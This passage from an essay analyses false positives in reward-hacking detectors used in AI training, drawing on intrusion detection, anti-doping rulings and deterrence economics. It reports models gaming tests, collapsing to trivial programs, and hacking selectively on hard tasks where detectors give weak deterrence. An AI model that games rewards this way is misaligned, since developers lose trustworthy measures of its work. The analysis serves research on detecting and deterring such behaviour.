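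Some of the 30 false positives were also reasonable given the text. Most came from a version of the task whose instructions told the model to repeat an answer it had supposedly given earlier. GPT-5 correctly recognised this as an instruction to hack, but the model given the instruction didn't reliably follow it, so the flag counted as wrong.

### How the balance shifts during training

If penalties work, hacking becomes rarer, so a growing share of penalties falls on honest attempts even if the detector doesn't change. The next table shows 10,000 attempts at each stage of a training run in which hacking falls from 50% to 1% of attempts. The catch rate is again 90% and the false-positive rate is 5%.

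| Base rate | Caught hacks | Wrongful penalties | Wrongful share of all penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 5% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 18% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 33% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 51% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 85% |

The number of wrongful penalties only doubles, and each honest attempt still has the same 5% chance of receiving one. The share of penalties that are wrongful rises so steeply because the number of caught hacks falls nearly to zero.

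Clearer instructions can also reduce hacking. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every transcript. With the strictest of the three prompts, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. For the same illustrative detector, that drop would raise the share of penalties that fall on honest solutions from 10% to 37%. The clearer instructions would still be an improvement, since they prevented most of the cheating.

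The base rate of reward hacking can be even lower at the start of training. The untrained LeetCode model had a rate of 0.09%, at which about 98% of the illustrative detector's penalties would be wrongful. Without countermeasures, the model's rate later reached 79%, at which fewer than 2% of the penalties would be wrongful.

A developer who watches only the share of flagged attempts can easily misread this. In the table, that share falls from 47.5% to 5.85% and could never drop below 5%, even if hacking stopped completely. If *r* is the share of attempts that the detector flags, then *r* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and the developer can solve for the base rate:

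*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

With *r* at 5.85%, this gives 1%. If the true false-positive rate were 5.5% instead of 5%, it would give 0.4%. When the base rate is low, a small error in the detector's assumed false-positive rate causes a large relative error in the estimate of the model's behaviour.

Having people check every flag removes most false positives from the estimate, but it doesn't reveal the hacks the detector missed. For that reason, UK AISI reports its cheating rates as lower bounds. CAISI gives a similar warning about its figures, despite its human checks.

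The table also assumes a constant catch rate. If training removes the hacks that the detector recognises and leaves the ones it misses, the catch rate will fall too. At a base rate of 1%, halving the catch rate to 45% would raise the share of penalties that fall on honest solutions from 85% to 92%.

A drop in precision alone does not justify switching off a detector. When hacking stops, every remaining flag is a mistake and precision is zero, however useful the detector has been. If the threat of a penalty keeps hacking rare, switching off the detector could bring hacking back.

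### What Axelsson showed about rare events

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before it arose in AI training. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small office network that logs a million records a day. If there were two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, only about two in every 100,000 records would show traces of an intrusion. The base-rate fallacy means ignoring this rate when judging how likely an alarm is to indicate a real intrusion.

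If the system detects every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it detects only 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58% are still real. But if it wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real, even if it detects every intrusion. When intrusions are this rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of real alarms far more than catching more intrusions does.

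The same holds for reward hacking, though at less extreme rates. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hacks, and we want 90% of the attempts it flags to be hacks. It can wrongly flag up to 10% of honest attempts if half of all attempts are hacks, but only about 0.1% if hacks make up 1%. Confirming such a low rate takes thousands of honest examples. Khursheed, Morris and Roger had 596 from software projects, in which a rate of 0.1% would produce less than one false flag on average.

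Axelsson worried mainly about the person receiving the alarms. Research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would stop trusting a system well before half of its alarms were false. A training algorithm, by contrast, penalises every flagged solution, whether 95% or 15% of the flags are correct.

### When a second check helps

A second check can remove many of the wrongful penalties if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the last row of the training table, the detector flags 90 hacks and 495 honest attempts. If a second detector with the same error rates but independent errors examines only those 585, it flags 81 of the hacks and about 25 of the honest attempts. Penalising only the attempts that both detectors flag raises precision from 15% to 77%, but misses nine more hacks. Because the second detector examines fewer than 6% of all attempts,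 the developer can use one that is slow and expensive to run.

If the second detector makes the same mistakes as the first, all 495 honest attempts remain flagged. Even partial overlap removes most of the benefit. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false positives and still confirms 81 hacks, about 248 honest attempts are still penalised and precision is only 25%.

The relevant false-positive rate for the second detector is how often it flags honest attempts that the first detector has already flagged. These attempts are likely to look the most suspicious, so the second detector's ordinary false-positive rate is the wrong number to use. If one judge misreads an honest lookup table, a second judge may misread it too, so running the program on new inputs is a better second check. When the first detector is a hidden test, a judge can serve as the second check, because it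 can recognise a correct algorithm that failed for being slow.

There is little evidence on how often detectors make the same mistakes. Biddulph and Carroll had two people label 120 items that language-model judges had also labelled. The people and the judges had the most difficulty with the same categories, especially written reasoning in which a model appeared to follow a hint or flatter a user without stating its motive. Shared difficulty makes shared mistakes more likely, but Biddulph and Carroll didn't count how often two judges wrongly flagged the same item.

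Replacing GPT-5 with Claude Opus 5 changed 4.2% of the verdicts on instructions and 18% of those on written reasoning, so the two models didn't make all the same errors. But when one author reviewed eight of the disagreements, he or she agreed with Opus 5 in five cases and GPT-5 in three, and two or three were close calls. A second model may not be any more accurate when the rule is unclear.

A different kind of check can also turn out to be redundant. Gabor and colleagues saw only minimal improvement from hidden tests.

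Combining detectors can also raise the false-positive rate. If either detector's flag is enough for a penalty, two independent detectors with 5% false-positive rates wrongly flag almost 10% of honest attempts. The rate also rises when a detector examines each action in a long attempt separately. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per action and independent errors, it would wrongly flag about 10% of honest 100-action attempts.

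Another option is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) argues that acting on every alarm is costly when intruders are rare, while ignoring alarms makes the detection system useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. A training system could wait for several flags on the same task before imposing a penalty. But honest solutions to the same task often resemble each other, so several flags may be the same mistake repeated.

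### Precision and the incentive to be honest

Precision is the share of penalties that go to hacks, and it can fall without weakening the incentive to work honestly. In the training example, an honest attempt has a 5% chance of a penalty and a hack has a 90% chance, whether hacks make up half of all attempts or only 1%. Precision falls from 95% in the first case to 15% in the second, but the consequences of each choice stay the same.

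## What anti-doping shows about standards of proof

Estimating how many penalties are wrongful requires knowing the detector's false-positive rate. In sport, a false positive can end a career, so athletes have challenged these rates before arbitrators. Anti-doping agencies have had to explain how they set their limits, and in one prominent case their explanation did not persuade the arbitrators.

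### How a doping case works

An officer takes blood or urine from an athlete and splits it into an A sample and a B sample. A laboratory accredited by the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which coordinates anti-doping rules across sports, tests the A sample. If the result is positive, the athlete can have the B sample tested, and the charge then stands only if that result is also positive.

For many banned drugs, any amount the laboratory can identify counts as a positive result. Other substances occur naturally in the body, so laboratories need a decision limit, the value above which they report a positive. The threshold of a reward-hacking detector serves the same purpose.

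Anti-doping rules also impose strict liability. The Court of Arbitration for Sport explains in *CAS 2014/A/3488 World Anti-Doping Agency v. Mr Juha Lallukka*, a ruling on a Finnish skier, that athletes are responsible for any banned substance in their samples and that the anti-doping agency doesn't have to show intent, fault or negligence. Intent mainly affects the length of the ban. According to CCES (2025), Canada's anti-doping agency, the ban for the more serious class of substances is four years unless the athlete proves that the use was not intentional.

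The anti-doping agency must prove the violation to the arbitrators' "comfortable satisfaction", a standard higher than "more likely than not" but lower than the criminal standard of "beyond reasonable doubt". Arbitrators presume that an accredited laboratory followed its procedures. An athlete can rebut this by showing a departure from those procedures that could reasonably have caused the result, and the agency must then prove that it didn't.

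The anti-doping agency doesn't have to prove intent, so its case depends almost entirely on the measurement and the limit. The file check in *EvilGenie* was similarly strict because it ignored an agent's reason for changing a test file.

### Berry's objection to the Landis case

The American cyclist Floyd Landis won the 2006 Tour de France, then lost the title after a French laboratory reported synthetic testosterone in his urine. Two of three American arbitrators upheld the charge, as did the Court of Arbitration for Sport, and Landis received a two-year ban.

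In *The science of doping*, a commentary in *Nature*, the statistician Donald Berry (2008) called the quantitative evidence in the Floyd Landis case "non-informative". He took no position on whether Landis had doped. He argued that a positive result means little unless the laboratory knows how often its procedure flags clean athletes, because that rate is needed to calculate the probability that the athlete doped using Bayes' rule.

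More measurements also raise the chance of a false positive. If each measurement independently has a 1% chance of looking abnormal in a clean rider, ten samples measured once each give about a 10% chance of at least one abnormal result. If the laboratory measures four breakdown products of testosterone in each sample, and one abnormal value is enough, the chance rises to 33%. Errors in one person's measurements tend to occur together, so the true figure would probably be lower, but only a trial of the whole procedure on clean athletes could establish it. The laboratory also has to decide in advance how many abnormal values count as a positive test. In the Landis case, experts disagreed over whether one abnormal breakdown product was enough or two were needed.

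*Nature*'s editors agreed with Berry. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *The Science of Doping*, they wrote that adopting limits without rigorous verification produces an arbitrary test whose error rates "can never be known".

Anti-doping scientists defended the chemistry. In *Advocacy versus impartial scientific review*, Larry Bowers (2009) answered another critic of the Landis case by reviewing the carbon isotope data. Synthetic testosterone usually contains a slightly different mix of carbon isotopes from the body's own steroids, and the laboratory had tested for that difference. But even a correct measurement doesn't show how often clean riders have a similar difference.

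Sottas, Saudan and colleagues (2008), of the Swiss anti-doping laboratory, replied to Berry in *Doping*, a letter to *Nature*. They argued that a paradigm shift had already taken place in testing. The group was working on limits for individual athletes. In *From population- to subject-based limits of T/E ratio to detect testosterone abuse* (2008), it used a database of more than 15,000 steroid profiles to study the ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone, a related natural steroid. The ratio varies little within one person but widely between people, so a single limit for everyone can flag clean athletes whose ratio is naturally high and miss dopers whose ratio is naturally low.

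The Athlete Biological Passport tracks an athlete's biological markers over time. In *The Athlete Biological Passport*, Sottas, Robinson and colleagues (2011) call it the new paradigm in testing. Tracking each athlete removes one important cause of false positives, but agencies still have to measure how often clean athletes' markers depart from their own pattern.

WADA defended its limits more broadly in Play the Game's *New study points to systemic shortfalls of scientific integrity in anti-doping*, replying to two later critics, Roger Pielke and Erik Boye. It said that independent scientists set the limits, other scientists routinely review them, and legal challenges rarely succeed. The last point is weak evidence of accuracy, because an athlete who tests positive has to find the laboratory's mistake.

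Pielke and Boye describe a case in which anti-doping authorities found a mistake but did not tell the athlete. The Saudi footballer Alaa Al-Kowaibki received a one-year suspension in 2010 after a positive test at a laboratory in Malaysia. WADA later suspended the laboratory for many false positives, and used his case as part of its evidence when the laboratory appealed. He learned of this only in 2017.

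### Veerpalu and the growth-hormone limit

Growth hormone is hard to test for because the body releases it in bursts, and its concentration in the blood can vary up to 500-fold. Laboratories therefore measure the ratio between different molecular forms of the hormone. Injected hormone consists of a single form, so an injection raises the ratio. The test uses two kits with different antibodies, and in 2010 WADA set the limits for men at 1.81 for the first kit and 1.68 for the second. For a positive result, both the A and the B sample had to exceed both limits. The intended false-positive rate was no more than one in 10,000.

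WADA calculated these limits from a 2009 study of 300 athletes. It divided them by sex and into Caucasian and African groups, and used the African men's results because their higher ratios led to higher limits, which protect clean athletes. After WADA removed samples with too little hormone, 45 men remained for the first kit and 48 for the second. Samples this small can't directly show what ratio only one clean athlete in 10,000 would exceed, so WADA fitted a curve to the ratios and extended it far beyond the data. The limits therefore depended heavily on the curve's shape.

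Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian cross-country skier with two Olympic gold medals, gave a blood sample in January 2011. All four of his ratios exceeded the limits, and the International Ski Federation banned him for three years. The Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned the ban in *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation* (2013). The arbitrators accepted that the test itself was reliable, but the federation had not convinced them that the limits were.

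Their main concern was the small number of samples. Before the limits took effect, a follow-up study added only 38 usable men's samples for the second kit, and a later one added 352. WADA had also excluded some samples without adequately explaining which ones or why. It is correct to exclude dopers' samples from the reference group, but excluding a clean athlete's sample because the ratio looks suspicious makes the limit too low, which is most likely to harm athletes with naturally high ratios.

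WADA's account of the curve also changed during the case. Its experts first indicated that all the studies had used a lognormal curve. The federation later explained that the follow-up studies had used a gamma curve because the lognormal one fitted their data badly. It appeared to the Court of Arbitration for Sport that a lognormal curve would have given significantly higher limits in those studies.

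The arbitrators said that many factors suggested Veerpalu had taken growth hormone, and they did not conclude that he was clean. The test also had a good record. The federation reported 12 positives from more than 10,000 tests. Four of these athletes had admitted using the hormone and one had medical permission for it. Even if the other seven were all clean, only about 0.07% of tests would have been false positives. Few reward-hacking detectors have a false-positive rate near 0.07%, but that is still seven times the rate WADA had promised.

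In a statement quoted by FasterSkier, WADA said it was deeply disappointed and promised to establish the limits again. University teams in Montreal and Paris then analysed 21,943 measurements from routine tests and specified their exclusions in a peer-reviewed paper. They left out nine athletes who had admitted doping or accepted a ban, but kept suspicious results and three positives that the athletes had appealed, however extreme the values. The men's limit stayed at 1.81 for the first kit and rose from 1.68 to 1.87 for the second.

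| | Kit 1, A sample | Kit 1, B sample | Kit 2, A sample | Kit 2, B sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2010 limit** | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| **2014 limit** | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| **Andrus Veerpalu** | 2.62 | 2.73 | 3.07 | 2.00 |
| **Patrick Sinkewitz** | 2.45 | 3.16 | 2.43 | 2.34 |
| **Juha Lallukka** | 3.74 | 3.44 | 2.82 | 2.65 |

Veerpalu's results would also have been positive under the new limits. The arbitrators were still right to doubt the old limits, because the better study raised the limit for the second kit by 11%.

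Two Finnish tribunals cleared the skier Juha Lallukka because of the Veerpalu ruling. The Court of Arbitration for Sport later accepted the new limits and found that his ratios broke the rules under either version of the limits. Before the new limits existed, arbitrators had also found that the German cyclist Patrick Sinkewitz broke the rules, because his ratios were too high for uncertainty about the limits to matter. A badly estimated limit mostly harms people whose results fall close to it.

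### Trace amounts and contamination

Many banned drugs have no decision limit. In *Are doping tests in sports trustworthy?* (*EMBO Reports*, 2022), Nissen-Meyer, Skotland and Boye argue that the lack of a limit leads to athletes being punished for contaminated food, medicines or cosmetics. Modern instruments can detect smaller amounts of a drug than routine contamination checks in pharmaceutical factories can. Some laboratories have more sensitive equipment than others, so the same urine sample can test positive in one and negative in another.

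One of their examples is the Polish canoeist Adam Seroczynski, who tested positive at the 2008 Beijing Olympics for clenbuterol, a drug that Chinese farmers also used in meat production. His urine contained less than 0.4 nanograms per millilitre, and WADA only required its laboratories to be able to detect 2 nanograms. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) argued that any amount was a violation, that the source was irrelevant, and that contaminated food would have produced other positives. He lost his appeal. Years later, a German broadcaster revealed that samples from Jamaican sprinters and others at the same Games had also contained clenbuterol. The IOC said it had not acted on those samples because the amounts, all below 1 nanogram, were most consistent with contaminated meat.

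Nissen-Meyer and colleagues also compare two American athletes who blamed contaminated meat for traces of anabolic steroids. The Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared the long jumper Jarrion Lawson after he had spent 18 months suspended, but upheld the ban on the runner Shelby Houlihan.

A trace of a drug may be all that remains of a large dose taken weeks earlier, so a high fixed limit would clear some dopers along with the contaminated athletes. Nissen-Meyer and colleagues accept that a few cheats would escape, but doubt that doping would become more common, because the current system already catches so few. Their view is plausible for limits just above the level that contaminated food produces, but less convincing for drugs that athletes could take in small, timed doses to stay under a published limit.

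WADA's new rules deal with contamination mainly by shortening bans. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, the new Code takes effect on 1 January 2027. The old rules allowed a shorter ban, or only a reprimand, when an athlete could trace a positive test to a contaminated product such as a supplement. The new Code extends this to contamination from any source. Triathlon Magazine's *Contamination* lists food and drink, the environment, physical contact and shared objects as examples.

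The new Code also cuts the maximum ban from four years to two for athletes who can't identify the source at all, if reliable scientific evidence shows that the result doesn't fit intentional use. But the athlete still bears the burden of proof, as CCES noted of a draft, and two years is a long ban for someone who may have eaten contaminated meat.

### Whether testing deters doping

Laboratory tests detect far fewer dopers than surveys suggest there are. *Competitive performance as a discriminator of doping status in elite athletes* (Hopker, Griffin and colleagues, 2023) cites WADA figures in which the share of positive samples fell from 1.76% in 2012 to 0.77% in 2021.

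Ulrich and colleagues surveyed athletes about doping at two international competitions in 2011 and published the results in 2018. They used randomised response, in which chance determines whether a person answers the sensitive question or a harmless one. Researchers can then estimate the overall share who doped without knowing whether any particular athlete did. Nissen-Meyer and colleagues summarise the result as 30% or higher, and Play the Game as about half of the athletes. A later analysis, which Hopker and colleagues use, puts the figure for one of the events, the athletics World Championships, at 21.2% over the previous 12 months. Blood tests at the 2011 and 2013 championships suggested 15% to 18%. The survey estimates depend on assumptions about how honestly and carefully people answer, but even the lowest of these figures is many times the share of positive tests.

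Most of that gap could exist even if the tests were perfect. Hopker and colleagues imagine that 21.2% of athletes dope for four weeks a year and that everyone takes one perfect test on a random day. Each doper would have a 1 in 13 chance of testing positive, so only 1.6% of all athletes would test positive. The low share of positives therefore reflects the timing of tests as well as their accuracy.

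Bowers, the scientist who defended the Landis data, said in a Clinical Chemistry podcast that athletes' belief that they could be caught is central to deterrence. His organisation, the US Anti-Doping Agency, gave no notice for about two-thirds of its tests. Results in several sports changed after agencies introduced the biological passport and tests outside competition, which suggests that some athletes doped less. This evidence is indirect, because training, equipment and the mix of competitors change too.

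The surveys show that many athletes dope despite testing, but nobody knows how many would dope without it. Pielke and Boye argue that agencies could learn much more about which policies work by measuring doping regularly and publishing the results.

### Unusual improvement as a sign of doping

Hopker and colleagues also tested whether a sudden improvement in an athlete's results is a sign of doping. They analysed 100 and 800 metre race times from more than 12,000 runners, mostly between 2011 and 2022. Their model adjusted for age and conditions such as wind, then calculated the probability that a runner had improved more over a year than 75% of runners of the same age. They compared these probabilities with later doping sanctions.

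The scores were only moderately useful. In random pairs of one runner who later received a sanction and one who did not, the sanctioned runner had the higher score 65% to 70% of the time at ages 19 to 23, and 55% to 65% of the time at ages 24 to 29. Guessing would give 50%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 78% to 80%, which doesn't match these results. In one example with 21-year-olds, a threshold that flagged 10% of unsanctioned runners caught 57% of those who received a sanction within three years. The paper lists only three sanctioned runners for that age and period, so the true catch rate could be very different.

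Some runners without a sanction were surely doping, which makes the method look worse than it is. Hopker and colleagues correct for this with a formula:

observed accuracy = (1 − *r*) × 0.5 + *r* × true accuracy

Accuracy here is the share of random pairs that the score ranks correctly, and *r* is the share of unsanctioned runners who are clean. If 21.2% of runners dope and a tenth of those who dope are sanctioned, *r* is about 0.81, and an observed accuracy of 70% means a true accuracy of about 75%. A developer whose "honest" examples include undiscovered hacks will underestimate a detector's accuracy in the same way.

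Even after that correction, improvement is poor evidence against an individual. If one runner in five dopes, and a detector catches 57% of dopers but also flags 10% of clean runners, about 41% of the runners it flags are clean. Hopker and colleagues say that unusual improvement can't prove doping and recommend using it to decide whom to test more closely.

Developers could likewise check a surprisingly good AI solution by running it on new inputs or having a person read it. Penalising it for being surprising would be especially harmful under GRPO, which reinforces a success most strongly when the other attempts at the task fail.

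### What carries over to AI training

A developer who reports a detector's false-positive rate should also report how many honest attempts the figure is based on. If a detector flags none of *n* honest attempts, its true false-positive rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. With a sample of 45, as in WADA's first study, that limit is about 7%. Showing directly that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 honest attempts without a false positive, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

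The choice of honest attempts matters as much as their number. If a developer removes strange-looking solutions from the sample because they might be hacks, the measured false-positive rate will be too low, just as it would be if WADA removed clean athletes with high ratios. It is better to investigate each one, keep it if it is honest, and record the reason for every exclusion. A developer who tries many prompts and thresholds will also find some that do well by luck, so the final combination needs to be tested on honest attempts that weren't used to choose it.

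Developers can also deliberately train a model to hack, as Khursheed, Morris and Roger did, and measure how often the hacks are caught. Anti-doping agencies can't do the same with athletes. In the Veerpalu case, the ski federation argued that it would be unethical to give elite athletes growth hormone just to check the test.

A single false positive does much more harm in anti-doping than in AI training. A doping ban can take years from an athlete's career, which justifies aiming for one false positive in 10,000. A wrongly flagged training attempt loses its reward once, and the model makes millions of others. Scattered mistakes among so many attempts may do little damage, but a detector that repeatedly flags the same kind of honest solution will teach the model to avoid that kind of solution.

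Veerpalu regained his eligibility on appeal after two years, but a model cannot appeal. The training algorithm acts on a penalty almost immediately, and later updates build on the result. A developer who discovers a faulty detector can return to an earlier saved version of the model, but loses all the training since then. It is therefore worth checking the detector before training begins and storing flagged attempts for later review. Pielke and Boye point out that anti-doping laboratories can keep negative samples for years in case a better test finds something, but need to keep positive ones for only three months unless someone challenges the result.

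## How wrongful penalties weaken deterrence

A clean athlete who may fail the drug test anyway has less reason to stay clean. Wrongful penalties weaken deterrence by making honesty less rewarding, and in the simplest economic model they weaken it as much as missed cheating does by making dishonesty more rewarding. Economists usually credit this result to Ivan Png, who published it in 1986, though Lando's *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* (2004) traces the basic idea to the legal scholar Richard Posner.

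### The deterrence inequality

Suppose that honest work earns *h* on average before any penalties and cheating earns *g*. The penalty is *S*. With a catch rate of *t* and a false-positive rate of *f*, the average payoffs are:

- honest work: *h* − *fS*
- cheating: *g* − *tS*

Honest work pays better when

(*t* − *f*)*S* > *g* − *h*

The left side is how much more a cheat can expect to lose in penalties than an honest worker, and the right side is the gain from cheating when nobody checks. Statisticians call *t* − *f* Youden's index, or *J*. *J* is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags honest and cheating attempts equally often.

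*J* is the share of cheats caught minus the share of honest attempts wrongly flagged, so an extra percentage point of false positives lowers it as much as catching one percentage point fewer cheats. A detector that catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts deters no better than one that catches 80% and never flags an honest attempt. Both need a penalty of at least 1.25 times the gain from cheating. At a *J* of 0.4, the penalty has to be at least 2.5 times the gain. At a *J* of zero, no penalty is large enough, because cheating and honest attempts receive the same penalty on average.

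A one-percentage-point rise in the false positive rate weakens deterrence as much as a one-point rise in the share of hacks missed, but when hacking is rare it affects far more cases. If 100 of 10,000 attempts are hacks, the first adds 99 wrongful penalties and the second adds one missed hack. Each wrongful penalty therefore does little harm to deterrence when hacking is rare, although there may be many of them.

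### The inequality with real rewards

The LeetCode experiment by Wong and colleagues provides actual rewards to put into the formula: 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. Let the penalty be 3*w*, so that *w* = 1 is the standard penalty. Assume that a hack always gets the full 3.5 before penalties and that honest code always compiles and passes with probability *s*, the solve rate. The average rewards are then:

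- hacking: 3.5 − 3*wt*
- honest work: 0.5 + 3*s* − 3*wf*

Honest work wins when

*w*(*t* − *f*) > 1 − *s*

Wong and colleagues simulated a detector that was right 90% of the time by randomly reversing 10% of the correct labels. Hacking usually began when the model was solving about 35% of the puzzles. At that rate, with the standard penalty, hacking earns 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 and honest work earns 0.5 + 1.05 − 0.3 = 1.25, matching their figures. They say the detector wrongly penalises 10% of correct attempts, but the 1.25 figure requires it to penalise 10% of honest failures too. If it did not penalise honest failures, honest work would earn about 1.45.

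If the detector is right only 70% of the time, with *t* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.3, hacking earns 1.4 under the standard penalty and honest work earns 0.65. The developer would have to raise *w* above about 1.6 for honest work to earn more, and at that point both earn only about 0.09. If the detector is right half the time, hacking earns 1.95 more than honest work whatever the penalty.

### Harder tasks need better detectors

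A model gains more from hacking on tasks it rarely solves, because honest work earns less there. To deter hacking under the standard penalty, the detector's *J* has to exceed 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of tasks the model solves honestly. Wong and colleagues made three sets of puzzles, of which the untrained model solved 20%, 38% and 49%. The detector would need a *J* above 0.80 for the hardest set, 0.62 for the middle one and 0.51 for the easiest. As expected, hacking was less common in their training runs on the easier puzzles.

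Deterrence can fail on harder tasks even when it holds at the average solve rate. Suppose the model succeeds in 65% of attempts on half the puzzles and 5% on the other half, for an average of 35%. With the 90% detector and the standard penalty, honest work earns 2.15 on the easier half and 0.35 on the harder half, while hacking earns 0.8 on both. Always working honestly earns 1.25 on average, more than always hacking, but hacking only the harder puzzles earns about 1.48.

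So a developer who checks the inequality only for a whole training set may conclude that hacking lowers expected reward when it raises it on half the tasks. The solve rate also changes as the model learns. The detector needs a lower *J* on tasks the model begins to solve, but a developer who keeps adding harder tasks, to give the model something to learn, keeps raising the required *J*.

### When giving up pays best

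The model has a third choice. It can write a short program that compiles but makes no attempt to solve the puzzle. If the detector never flags such programs, this earns a safe 0.5. Honest work earns more only if *s* > *wf*, which sets an upper limit on the penalty. For honest work to be the best of the three choices, the penalty has to satisfy

(1 − *s*) / (*t* − *f*) < *w* < *s* / *f*

A penalty can satisfy both conditions only if the solve rate is higher than *f* / *t*. For the 90% detector this ratio is 0.11, so at a solve rate of 35% any *w* between about 0.8 and 3.5 works. For the 70% detector the ratio is 0.43, which is above the solve rate, so any penalty heavy enough to make hacking unattractive also makes honest work less attractive than giving up.

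The next table applies these limits to detectors that Wong and colleagues measured before training, again at a solve rate of 35%. The first three rows show the deception probe at three thresholds, and the others show language models used as judges.

| Detector | Catch rate | False-positive rate | *J* | Hacking pays less above *w* = | Giving up pays more above *w* = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, threshold 0.85 | 13% | 0.8% | 0.12 | 5.3 | 44 |
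| Probe, threshold 0.48 | 51% | 9.6% | 0.41 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Probe, threshold 0.29 | 88% | 39.7% | 0.48 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 67% | 4.2% | 0.63 | 1.04 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 67% | 3.5% | 0.64 | 1.02 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84% | 11.1% | 0.73 | 0.89 | 3.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 4.7% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 7.4 |

The probe's *J* is highest at the strictest threshold, 0.29, yet that is the only row in which no penalty works. *J* alone determines whether honesty can beat hacking, but whether honesty also beats giving up depends on the false-positive rate itself.

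These limits are optimistic, because the detectors became less accurate once training started. They also assume that the detector does not flag programs that make no real attempt at the task. If it flagged those as often as real attempts, it would penalise both equally, and honest work would always receive more reward than giving up.

In 12 of the 670 training runs by Wong and colleagues, the model gave up and its answers collapsed into useless output, though two of those cases occurred under a different reward scheme that gave partial credit. In the case they describe in detail, nearly all the attempts that the detector had been flagging were honest. The model came to write programs such as one that returned the number it was given, which earned 0.45. A developer would notice such a collapse quickly because the solve rate drops to almost nothing, but a model that gives up only on the hardest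 tasks would be much harder to notice.

### Mistakes about who and mistakes about what

Lando argues that Png's result applies to only one kind of legal error. Suppose someone is considering robbing a bank. If nobody robs it, they can't be wrongly convicted of the robbery. They might still be convicted of somebody else's crime, but they face that risk whether or not they rob this bank, so it gives them no reason to rob it.

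Lando shows the same thing with speeding. A court can misread a number plate and fine the wrong driver, or a faulty device can measure the wrong speed. Let *e* be the chance of paying for another driver's offence. A speeding driver expects to lose *tS* + *eS* and a careful driver expects to lose *eS*, so the difference is *tS* whatever the value of *e*. A faulty speed reading reduces this difference because it adds only to the careful driver's expected losses.

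Lando also considers indirect ways that convicting the wrong person might encourage crime, one being that the police stop searching for the real offender. Even if 10% of cases ended in a wrongful conviction, and the police would otherwise have caught the offender in 30% of those, the chance of punishment would fall by only about three percentage points.

The attempt that produced the code is known, so a reward-hacking detector's mistakes are about what was done. When a judge mistakes an honest lookup table for copied answers, the model receives the wrongful penalty only because it worked honestly in that way, and this weakens deterrence as Png described.

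A grading fault that removes the reward from a random 10% of attempts, whether hacked or honest, is roughly the training equivalent of the misread number plate. If a caught hack could be penalised twice, these random losses would cancel out in the comparison between hacking and honest work. If each attempt can lose its reward only once, the fault lowers *J* by a tenth, for example from 0.80 to 0.72, because some of the random losses fall on hacks that the detector would have caught anyway.

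### Who gets checked

*The effect of type-1 error on deterrence* (Lando and Mungan, 2018) disputes the equal-harm result even for mistakes about the act. One reason, given in the working paper of the same title, is that people who obey the law are generally less likely to end up in court. A false-positive rate of 10% among defendants matters less if few innocent people become defendants.

In training, the developer decides which attempts the detector checks. If it checks all of them, Png's result holds. If it checks only attempts that pass the tests, as Reflection's judge did for Beam, nearly every hack gets checked but honest attempts get checked only when they succeed. Honest work then earns 0.5 + 3*s* − 3*wfs*, and it beats hacking when

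*w*(*t* − *sf*) > 1 − *s*

At a solve rate of 35%, raising the false-positive rate by one percentage point weakens deterrence about a third as much as raising the rate of missed hacks by one percentage point.

Checking only passing attempts makes honest work the best choice at the probe's strictest threshold. When the probe checks every attempt under the standard penalty, hacking earns 0.86, giving up 0.50 and honest work 0.36. When it checks only passing attempts, honest work earns 1.13 and the other two rewards stay the same. With only passing attempts checked, honest work beats giving up as long as *wf* is less than 1, and some penalty will make honest work the best choice whenever the detector is better than chance.

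The advantage is smaller if successful solutions look more suspicious than failed ones, perhaps because they use cleverer methods. Hacks that fail the tests also go unpenalised, but they receive no extra reward.

### Playing safe

In Png's model, people choose between two acts. Lando points out that people can often lower their risk of wrongful punishment by being more careful than the law requires. A driver who worries about a faulty speed reading can drive well below the limit. In that case, wrongful punishment may produce too much caution instead of more crime. The driver has a reason to speed up only when the readings are so unreliable that slowing down barely helps.

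A model can choose between honest methods in the same way. Suppose that programs with lookup tables solve 50% of puzzles but the detector wrongly flags 30% of these programs, while plainer programs solve 35% and the detector wrongly flags 5%. Under the standard penalty, the first method earns 1.1 and the second 1.4. If the detector catches 75% of hacks, hacking earns 1.25. The model therefore earns the most by using the honest method that solves fewer puzzles. A developer who monitors only the hacking rate would not notice that the solve rate on those puzzles had fallen from 50% to 35%.

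The average false-positive rate can exaggerate the loss of deterrence. Training favours hacking only if it earns more reward on average than the best honest method, which the detector may rarely flag. The average is a better guide when every honest solution looks suspicious, as might happen when the task itself involves editing tests.

People can also avoid wrongful punishment by not taking part. Lando cites an example from Png in which courts sometimes misjudge how carefully a motorcyclist was riding, and these errors act like a tax on riding at all. A model can't decline a training task, but it can avoid wrongful penalties in a similar way by handing in an empty program.

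### Why fear of risk makes false positives worse

The inequality compares average payoffs, but people often care about more than the average. A wrongful €10 fine takes everything from someone who has only €10. A thief who has €10, steals another €10 and escapes the fine ends up with €20 instead of €10. Most people would feel the loss of their only €10 more than the gain of a second €10, so a wrongful fine has a larger effect than a missed one on the decision whether to steal.

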